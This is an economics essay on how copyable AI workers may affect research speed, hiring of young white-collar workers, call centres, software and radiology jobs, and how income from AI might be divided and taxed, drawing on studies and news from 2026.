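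Research sped up less than these figures might suggest. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Both reports can be true, because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, a project that took 100 days takes 64, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 60 days for choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results.

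Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. According to Decrypt, the company said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The next month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) links this to a faster release schedule.

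The company may have changed its mind after a month of new evidence, or the two statements may refer to different things. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its usual pace, so AI could be a major factor in its progress without accelerating it. A faster release schedule is a poor measure of acceleration, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. The October finding is better evidence because it came from tracking capabilities over time, while the November remark came from an interview.

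Neither company is a neutral source, because a reputation for self-improving AI attracts investors. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. In a statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark republished, staff at the leading laboratories say that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

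If copied researchers succeed, chips may replace people as the main constraint. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself and only compute limits the pace. An AI company would then have to decide how many chips to move from serving paying customers to running experiments. Restrepo's formula describes the same choice for the whole economy.

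### What faster growth would do for workers

In Restrepo's model with AI researchers, wages rise with technology, while output rises with both technology and compute. In the earlier example, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 40%. After ten years, workers earn about 2.6 times as much and the economy produces about 29 times as much. If labour's share of income starts at 10%, it falls below 1%.

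Growth and labour's share are just as closely linked in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Growth explodes in the simulation where labour's share falls to zero. In the one where people keep 3% of tasks for ever, labour's share approaches 100% and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, because those tasks limit output growth to the rate at which people improve.

During the transition, copied researchers could speed up both the building of machines and the automation of tasks people still do, the two sides of the race that Korinek and Suh describe. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that wages may rise or fall while output grows explosively and labour's share of income falls sharply. They also find that automating research alone may not transform growth.

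Slow AI progress would limit both the gains and the disruption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths. In the most modest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and about a tenth of a point to unemployment by 2030.

Copied researchers would also remove one reason an economy has needed people. In the older models, a larger population produces more scientists and therefore more ideas. In Restrepo's model, technology can keep improving while the population shrinks, and one more human scientist adds only as much to research as the compute needed to replace that person would.

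## Whether new work is still going to people

AI has been able to do some office work for several years, so employers' behaviour should already offer some evidence about the five views.

| View | What today's data should show |
|---|---|
| New jobs keep appearing | People who miss out on jobs that AI can do find other work, some of it new |
| Copies end the old pattern | Many employers stop hiring for a task soon after AI learns it, and new tasks quickly go to AI too |
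| Weak links protect wages | Where AI does only part of a job, the people who do the rest keep their jobs and may earn more |
| Scarce compute sets wages | Pay for work that AI can do falls towards the cost of the computing, even if people still do the work |
| Customers keep paying for people | Jobs that depend on personal contact keep growing |

Under any of these views, young people could lose office jobs without mass unemployment in 2026. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, as Carbonaro reported in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But national totals can hide large changes in small groups.

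### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford University provide the most closely watched evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of a study they first published in August 2025. They used records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from ADP, a company that runs other firms' payrolls. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

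Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

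Other jobs made up for much of the loss. For every 100 young workers employed in November 2022, 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had other jobs. By June 2026, the numbers were about 51 and 47, so growth elsewhere had replaced roughly two thirds of the lost jobs. This partly supports the optimists, though total employment at the same firms was growing. When dialling replaced telephone operators, it hurt the women who already had the job, while the next generation found other work. This time, the people who already have the jobs are keeping them and newcomers are missing out.

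The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave exposed jobs, but employers have hired fewer of them. An employer can shrink its workforce this way without laying anyone off. If 1,000 people work in an office and 200 leave in a year, hiring only 150 replacements cuts the staff by 5% that year. Low layoff rates are therefore weak evidence that automation is having no effect.

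Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how people in different occupations use the AI model Claude. Some mostly hand over tasks, while others mostly use it to help with work they still do themselves. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 10% lower for the youngest workers, and the difference was much smaller for older ones. Where using Claude for help was one standard deviation more common, employment growth was about 2% higher for workers in their forties. This pattern fits the idea that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job, and it is the study's best evidence that AI is involved in the employment changes.

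Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay has changed less than employment, with little difference in base pay between more and less exposed young workers. Edlich and Slok (2026) found almost the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in those that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

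The two findings could both be right. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions and tips, so the Stanford data could miss some of the fall in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same employer. A study of whole occupations could easily miss a fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample. Edlich and Slok's result, if correct, fits Restrepo's model, in which people can keep their work but lose pay as computing gets cheaper. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages, in which case pay would adjust later.

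### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and the pandemic had already disrupted schools and offices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore checked how much of the gap remained after allowing for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed groups, at firms with records going back to 2018.

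| Difference taken into account | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

The last figure is small enough, given its margin of error, that it could be due to chance.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but it is unclear how to interpret that change. If AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the true figure is closer to 18 points. If graduates are struggling for other reasons, it is closer to 9. One such reason could be a long-term oversupply of graduates. Gad Levanon, the chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, blames both this and AI, according to BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*. However, Brynjolfsson and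 colleagues found a similar gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

The test for interest rates is weaker than the table suggests, because its measure comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may not capture how higher rates affect a bank or a consultancy. The role of remote work is also disputed. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found an effect of AI. They also found the same pattern in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

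Over-hiring during the pandemic can explain only part of the decline. Employment in the most exposed occupations pulled ahead of the least exposed by about 13 points by mid-2020, and has since fallen back by about 30. By November 2022, the two groups were back to their pre-pandemic relative position. A simple correction would have ended there, but the most exposed occupations kept falling further behind for more than three years.

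A more serious doubt is that the gap may be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. But government administrative data show a similar pattern by age and industry, so the gap is unlikely to exist only at ADP's clients.

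The headline figure is also now calculated differently. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%, after adjusting for events at each firm. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison, which gave 15% for July 2025. The latest estimates within individual firms still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms are in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

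### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the group RAISE US calculated this shortfall in a November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

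The researchers think employers are not hiring these workers in the first place, as in the Stanford study. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The size of the shortfall depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. More of the workforce is now reaching retirement and immigration has slowed, so the economy might have added fewer jobs even without AI. But these two changes do not explain why white-collar work shrank while other work grew.

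The report's evidence about beginners is weaker. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. If that average was 40%, for example, the share fell to about 37% to 39%. Across the whole economy, the entry-level share hardly changed.

Recent job openings offer some evidence that new work is still going to people. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that in October 2026 openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields where AI can do much of the work. But the hiring rate across the economy stayed at 3.4%. AI may also have made openings a less reliable guide to hiring, because it makes it easy for employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

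In November the economy lost 6,000 jobs, though forecasters had expected a gain of more than 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year, less than inflation of nearly 4%, so real wages fell. These figures cover the whole economy, not just office work. Transport and warehousing lost about 13,000 jobs that month, while health care, which depends heavily on personal contact, added 17,000. An ageing population would increase demand for care whether or not AI replaced anyone.

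### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is one of the first jobs that AI companies tried to automate. The forum post *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI. Call centres still employ many people despite this difference, so price is not the only thing that matters.

Call centres are shrinking much more slowly than that. Their worldwide employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow along with other office work, but after ChatGPT came out they stalled or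 declined while other white-collar jobs kept growing. That makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation.

Offshoring is a better explanation for the decline in rich countries. According to Contact Center Pipeline (2026), the United States had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and has about 2,753,000 now, a loss of about 106,000. The Philippines added roughly 60,000 contact-centre and related jobs in 2025 alone. To the extent that those jobs came from American companies, the work moved to other people, not to machines. But moving a job abroad does not reduce the number of jobs in the world, so the global decline is better evidence of automation than the American one.

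The growth in the Philippines also shows that AI can be good for call centres. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in May that overseas call centres were still expanding. One possible reason is that AI helps companies buy work from people who speak other languages. A 2025 study cited by The Straits Times found that AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. Whether that creates jobs depends on demand. If each agent gets 15% more done, a call centre needs about 4% more people when clients send 20% more work, but about 9% fewer when they send only 5% more.

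Philippine employers have lowered their expectations for growth in outsourcing jobs. Their industry association had aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, which would require growth of about 9.6% a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4% a year, close to the rate in 2025. The Straits Times notes that the original target may have been too ambitious, and that proposed American restrictions on offshoring could also discourage hiring. The association's figures may differ from Revelio Labs' partly because they come from different sources.

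People who leave call centres in middle-income countries usually find other work, but it is seldom better. About half of those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, software or similar fields, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Many people experience reinstatement this way. Related occupations are growing, but most of the people who lost their old work don't get into them.

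The slow decline suggests that cheap copying alone is not enough to replace workers quickly. Call centres have had access to cheap copies for years, and some large companies dismissed their agents and soon rehired them. According to the forum post, this is because the technology is not good enough yet. Once it is, change could be quick, because American contact centres lose between 30% and 45% of their staff every year. A centre that stopped hiring could shrink by a third in a year without dismissing anyone.

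### Software and radiology

Software is the closest test of what copied AI workers do to a profession, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that AI already writes most of their code. Fewer jobs seem to be open to beginners. Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reports that entry-level jobs fell from 43% to 28% of all software jobs. Their share fell just as much in consulting, from 41% to 26%.

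ABC 17 News reported that, among more than 120,000 employees at large public technology companies, the share aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025. Most of this fall could have happened without dismissals, because about half of any group aged 21 to 25 turns 26 within two and a half years. If the companies had kept everyone and hired nobody, the share would have fallen to around 7.5%, so the figures suggest that hiring of young people nearly stopped.

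AI cannot have been the main cause at first. In 2023, the best models solved only 4.4% of the problems in a software engineering test that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention. Companies could not have replaced many programmers with such models, but they may have been cutting back after the pandemic hiring boom. A 2022 change in American tax law had also stopped them from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. By 2024 the best score was 71.7%, so AI is a more plausible cause of what has happened since.

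The gap in the Stanford result barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller without technology firms, so AI's skill at coding alone is hard to accept as the explanation. AI may be affecting many kinds of office work at once, or something else, such as the oversupply of graduates, may be affecting all of them.

Programmers' pay gives little sign that demand for them has collapsed. After ChatGPT came out, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference has since narrowed. AI may have made beginners more valuable, as the weak-link view would suggest. But beginners' average pay would also rise, even if nobody got a raise, if companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid ones.

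When AI writes the code, a programmer still has to decide what to build and check that it works. People have usually learned these skills by writing simpler programs first. A company that hires no beginners may save money now but run short of experienced programmers later, unless AI has learned to do their work by then. Demand for software also affects hiring. If AI halves the labour needed for each program but customers order three times as many, employers need 50% more programmers.

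Figures collected by an anonymous website, crux research graph, suggest that American hospitals still want more radiologists, although people have been predicting the end of the profession since 2016. The number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, which is little evidence about the effect of recent AI, but training places reached a record 1,478 in 2026. Radiologists handled about 25% more cases in 2025 than in 2018. By the end of 2025, the US regulator had approved 1,104 AI devices for radiology, all to assist a radiologist rather than work alone.

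The legal liability that Garicano pointed to protects radiologists' jobs even from software that reads scans very well. It protects call-centre agents and most programmers much less, since few of them need a licence or have to sign off on their work. Radiology is therefore good evidence that automating a task need not eliminate a job, but it is a poor guide to jobs that an employer can legally hand over entirely to an AI worker.

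### New jobs and how long people keep them

More than 1.3 million new jobs have emerged worldwide, according to LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026). That is fewer than the 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing from the United States alone. The LinkedIn count is incomplete, because new occupations are hard to track. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* argues that official statistics don't reliably capture jobs that new technologies create. For example, the Census Bureau's index of job titles can lag by decades.

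New work can also appear inside existing jobs, where it wouldn't show up in a list of job titles. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that new tasks could take up more than 15% of working time for over 70% of American workers. Demand for "AI fluency" has grown 11-fold since 2022. They expect the economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but about 11 million people may have to change occupation, and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Their forecast supports the case for reinstatement only if people keep the new tasks long enough to make the retraining worthwhile.

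Nobody can tell from a count of new jobs whether new work is still going to people. Suppose 100,000 people learn to supervise AI agents this year. The count would be the same whether they did the job for twenty years or a better model took it over in two. To tell the difference, researchers would have to list the tasks in a new occupation when it first appears and check every year how many still go to people. This would test the central claim about copying far more directly than employment figures do.

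### Whether employers are changing at the same time

If copying makes AI different from earlier machines, hiring should change at many employers soon after a new model appears, because a new skill reaches every copy at once.

The changes are widespread. Goldman Sachs found that job growth has slowed since late 2022 in industries where AI can automate much of the work, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to the Korean news site Newsway (2026). The Stanford gap also appears outside technology firms. But higher interest rates also affected many employers at once and could have produced the same pattern, as could ordinary software that replaced junior staff.

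The timing looks less like copying, because the gap has grown steadily rather than in jumps. By the Stanford measure, it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Steady growth fits both the slow work of connecting AI to each employer's records and checking its output, and gradual improvement in the models. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to compare hiring for a particular task before and after a model first became able to do it.

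Employers could hire fewer people before AI can do the work, because they expect it to do so soon. BambooHR reports that many employers see no reason to invest in training graduates for jobs they expect AI to automate soon. Suppose it costs $30,000 to train a recruit, who then earns the company $15,000 a year more than their pay. The company needs two years to recover the money. If it expects AI to take over in 18 months, it will not hire, even if AI can't do the job today. Cheap copying strengthens the incentive not to hire, because once a developer has taught a model the job, no employer has to pay to train a person for it. If the model arrives later than expected, employers will need recruits again, and some of the missing jobs will come back.

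## Who receives the income when one worker can be copied

When an AI worker takes over a task, the employer stops paying a wage and pays for copies instead. Something similar happened to entertainers in the twentieth century, when broadcasting let one performance reach audiences who would otherwise have bought tickets to many shows.

### What television did to entertainers

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few performers earn far more than rivals who are nearly as good. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *perfectly competitive superstars*, his explanation requires that lesser talent be a poor substitute for greater talent and that many people be able to enjoy the same performance at once.

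Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, tested this theory on American television. In Koenig's version of the model, a show earns

π × (s × t)^(1/φ)

where π is the price of entertainment, s is the size of the stage, t is the performer's talent and φ measures how hard it is to reach a larger audience. The best performers get the largest stages, and their pay rises with what the show earns.

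Suppose that an ordinary performer's show earns $100, and that a star has twice the talent and a stage twice as large. If φ is 2, the star's show earns $200. If television lowers φ to 1, the star's show would earn $400 at the old price. But the star now attracts other performers' customers, so the price of entertainment falls. If the price falls by 40%, the star's show earns $240 and the ordinary performer's show earns $60.

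Early television stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local performers a much larger audience. The government decided which cities got stations first, mainly by fixed characteristics such as population. In 1948 it stopped issuing licences for four years because of an error in its model of signal interference. Koenig could therefore compare cities that already had a station with cities that were due to get one next.

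A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who earned as much as the top 1% of Americans, from about 4% to 8%. The gains were much smaller just below that level, and the number of entertainers with mid-level pay fell. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% where people could receive a television signal. The cities that missed out on a station showed none of these changes, which is strong evidence that television caused them.

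In a February 2021 draft, Koenig estimated that television nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers. The potential audience grew even more, from an average of 1,165 people at a live show to about 75,000 households for the median station. Stars received roughly a fifth of the extra revenue.

Stars also gained more where employers had to compete for them. Koenig found that the share of entertainers in the top 1% rose by about ten percentage points in cities with several stations, though the margin of error is wide, and barely rose in cities with only one.

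After videotape arrived in 1956, producers could record a show once and broadcast it nationwide, and the local stars lost their gains. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show in Los Angeles, went back to giving piano lessons and playing at events such as shopping-mall openings.

Television stations had to share some of their revenue with stars because a star could refuse to appear or move to another station. An AI worker can do neither, so its earnings go to the owners of its weights and of the chips it runs on. People who compete with it are like the entertainers who never got on television.

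Copying may also concentrate income less when the work is routine. Koenig expects superstar effects only where talent is hard to replace. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the “superstar hypothesis”* (2023), Koenig gave the example that listening to two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than listening to one good show. But two average bookkeepers can often do the work of one excellent one. Employers could therefore choose a slightly worse AI bookkeeper if it were cheap enough, which limits what the owner of the best one can charge.

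### What one seller and several sellers would charge

Suppose an AI bookkeeper costs $1 billion to train and $10 an hour to run, and a better model replaces it after a year. Employers need 100 million hours of bookkeeping in that year and would otherwise pay people $40 an hour, or $4 billion in total. The table shows how that $4 billion is divided under different kinds of competition.

| Who sells the AI bookkeeper | Price per hour | Employers save | Running costs | Training costs | Developers' profit |
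|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $40 | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Two companies, each with its own model | $30 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| Anyone, because the weights are public | $10 | $3 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | −$1 billion |

A single company can charge just under the human wage, so employers gain almost nothing from switching to AI. Two companies that share the market must each charge $30 an hour to cover their costs. They may have to charge less, because they have already paid for training when they set their prices, and either could win customers by undercutting the other at any price above $10. With three companies, the price that covers everyone's costs rises to $40, the same as the human wage, because all the possible savings go into training three models to do the same job.

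Employers gain most when the weights are public, but the developer then has to recover the training cost in some other way or stop training new models. The calculation also assumes there are enough chips. If other industries wanted the same chips, chip owners could charge more, and some or all of the $3 billion saving would go to them instead.

Real prices suggest a mixture of these cases. Roodman and Bye found steep early price falls, which would fit a company losing a monopoly. It is hard to say how much of the fall comes from public weights such as Kimi K3's and how much from better chips and software.

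In the simulations in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, AI workers kept undercutting one another when they could see the prices that had won earlier jobs. But in a separate test, the ability to hold many jobs at once let the agents with the best reputations take most of the work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal amount and 1 when one participant has everything, was 0.70 when every job needed the same skill and 0.24 when jobs needed 64 different skills. One AI company may therefore find it easier to dominate a single occupation such as bookkeeping than the whole economy.

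### Why a higher price for AI may not help displaced workers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one industry use the AI to replace their unskilled workers, who crowd into the rest of the economy and push down pay there. They show that a high price for AI could hurt workers a second time, even though it gives employers more reason to keep them.

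The monopolist can charge no more than firms would pay people to do the same work. Suppose that making a product takes one hour of skilled work at $60 and two hours of unskilled work at $20 an hour, or $100 in total. If one use of the AI replaces the unskilled work, a firm will pay up to $40 for it. But once most firms have switched, the displaced workers' pay might fall to $15 an hour. A firm that returned to hiring people could then make the product for $90, so the monopolist could charge no more than $30.

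Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist selling AI typically charges the most that firms will pay. Up to that limit, a higher price doesn't bring jobs back, because each firm in the model automates the unskilled work either completely or not at all. The monopolist usually combines a fee per use with a fixed fee for access, so if a government caps only one, the monopolist can raise the other.

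They call the result a "double harm". Suppose a displaced worker's pay falls from $20 to $15 an hour, while cheap AI lowers the cost of living by 10%. The new pay buys what $16.67 used to buy. If the monopolist then raises its fees until the cost of living returns to its original level, the worker's pay buys only what $15 used to buy, and the worker still doesn't get the old job back.

Some of this depends on AI profits leaving the country, an assumption that is reasonable for most countries but less so for the United States, where shareholders and the government receive part of the money. Athey and Scott Morton reply that even profits that stay in the country may not be widely shared. The harm from higher prices would also be smaller if firms could automate gradually, because each price increase would then lead some firms to keep a few more workers.

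### Replaceable workers, AI builders and everyone else

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models this gradual kind of automation. It classifies workers by their relation to AI instead of by education. Replaceable workers, such as customer service agents, do work that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. Other workers, such as doctors and teachers, neither do work that AI can do nor build AI, but AI makes them more productive.

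In the simplest version, only the complementary workers build AI. An hour of their work produces A units, each of which replaces an hour of a replaceable worker's time. Competition lowers the price of a unit to what it costs to make, which is a builder's hourly wage divided by A. No employer will pay a replaceable worker more than that, so a builder earns A times as much as a replaceable worker.

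The table applies their formulas to an economy where the three groups are equally large and equally important. Every value starts at 100, when AI is just good enough to be worth using.

| AI units per hour of a builder's work (A) | Total output | Replaceable workers' pay | AI builders' pay | Other workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 69 | 139 | 104 |
| 4 | 116 | 46 | 186 | 116 |
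| 10 | 145 | 26 | 263 | 145 |

By the time AI is ten times as productive, the economy has grown by 45%, but replaceable workers have lost about three quarters of their pay. Retraining some of them as builders wouldn't narrow the gap between the two groups. Having more builders would lower builders' pay, but it would also make AI cheaper, which would lower the pay of the workers it replaces. Retraining would still help the people who moved into the better-paid group.

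Replaceable workers do better if they can also help to build AI, for example by checking its output. Their pay still falls for a while, but it rises with the economy once AI has replaced them in all other work. This recovery depends on AI not learning to do their AI-building work too.

If one company has a monopoly on AI in Jackson and Kanik's model, it sells less AI than competing companies would, so builders' pay rises less and replaceable workers' pay falls less. Athey and Scott Morton reach a gloomier conclusion about displaced workers, largely because firms in their model don't rehire anyone when the price of AI rises.

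The model has a serious weakness as a guide to copied workers because it treats AI like an ordinary product and assumes that twice as much AI takes twice as many engineers to build. Running more copies takes more chips and electricity, but not more engineers. The table therefore probably overstates how much of the income goes to engineers, and AI that could do their research would weaken their position further. Jackson and Kanik acknowledge that some of the gains would go to the owners of computing infrastructure, energy, land and data.

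### Where the money goes

In 2026, much of the money that customers and investors put into AI companies goes directly to the owners and makers of computing equipment. Anthropic's bill for a single quarter, for example, was almost $10 billion. Because chips are scarce, their suppliers can charge more than they could in a competitive market. Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips and warn that a single bottleneck like this can keep prices high for all AI users, even if the companies that sell models compete fiercely.

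Some of the money is paid as wages. While the building boom lasts, the well-paid construction workers on American data-centre projects are among the workers whose labour complements AI.

Businesses that use AI benefit from falling token prices, but the benefit may not last. If one accounting firm cuts its costs by using AI, its profits rise until its rivals do the same and competition forces them all to charge less. Consumers then gain from lower prices whether or not they have jobs, but lower prices don't provide them with an income.

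The owners' share of income matters more for inequality if few people are owners. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half of its wealth in housing, which would gain little from automation. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily invest in them. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

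America's Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to exceed even 0.75, because rich people save more and have access to better investments.

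### Taxing the gains

AI companies themselves have raised the idea of higher taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the answer will involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments could rely more on taxing capital gains, corporate income or lasting returns from AI.

In the economy with three kinds of workers, the government could tax the builders and give the money to the workers AI replaces. Restoring the replaced workers' original pay would take 22% of the builders' pay when A is 2, 29% when it is 4 and 28% when it is 10. The rate eventually falls because the builders' pay keeps growing, while the replaced workers' loss can't exceed 100. Making the two groups' pay equal, as it was at the start, would take a rate that keeps rising, from 25% to 38% to 45% for the same values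 of A.

A tax on AI companies' profits may bring in too little when workers first need help. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, a monopolist's profits don't cover the replaceable workers' losses until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Companies that are still losing money have no profits to tax.

They also find that a government could remove the harm from monopoly by capping the price of AI at its cost or by taxing away all the profit. Both policies work in their model because developers have no large training bill to recover. In the AI bookkeeper example, a price cap of $10 would leave the developer with a $1 billion loss. A tax on the $2 billion profit would be safer, though taking all of it would leave nothing to cover losses on models that fail.

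Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving. The capital tax must be global because owners can easily move their investments. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes more than eight years for the second country to have twice as much capital as the first. If automation raised the return to 100%, it would take less than a year.

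Albrecht objects that savers can escape even a global tax by saving less. Suppose savers want 5% a year after tax and the government takes half of their return. Companies then have to earn 10% on their machines, so they buy fewer, and workers become less productive.

Suppose workers receive two thirds of an economy's $100 billion income, σ is 1 and machines don't wear out. In the long run, the tax would reduce income to about $71 billion and wages from $67 billion to $47 billion. It would raise only $12 billion, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of it. Albrecht adds that the fall in capital is larger when machines replace people more easily.

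This argument against taxing capital heavily is strong while most people still live on wages, but much weaker once labour's share of income is close to zero, because people would then have hardly any wages to lose and would still gain from the revenue. The tax would slow growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

Other taxes would do less harm to investment. Landowners can't move their land abroad or produce less of it, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the roughly 5% of income that goes to their owners. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Albrecht cites, suggests taxing consumption. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, need not discourage saving. But it wouldn't stop capital ownership from becoming concentrated, which matters if wealth also brings political power.

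### Owning the computers instead

A government could also collect the income by owning compute. In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so public ownership would share out the gains directly. In the earlier example with 990,000 units of compute, each of the 1,000 workers earns $20 an hour and each unit earns $2. A public fund that owned a tenth of the compute would receive $198,000 an hour, or $198 for each worker.

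However, most of that money might have to go into new chips. If compute earned just enough to cover Albrecht's 30% yearly loss of value and a 3% return for savers, ten elevenths of the fund's income would pay for replacements, leaving each worker a dividend of $18 an hour. The dividend would be larger if chips stayed scarce enough to earn more than this. The government would also have to tax or borrow to buy the first chips before it had any income to share.

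Trammell and Patel briefly consider letting the state own all capital and share the proceeds equally. This could be efficient, since large investors can earn higher returns than small ones. They still prefer to redistribute capital among private owners, because that would spread power as well as income.

None of these policies would automatically help people in countries that import AI. If an American company's model replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, the Philippine government cannot tax the profits or most of the chips. It could instead tax local businesses' use of AI. If the American company were a monopolist already charging the most those businesses would pay, it would have to lower its price to keep them as customers, and so would bear the tax. If competition had pushed the price down to the running cost, local businesses and their customers would bear the tax.
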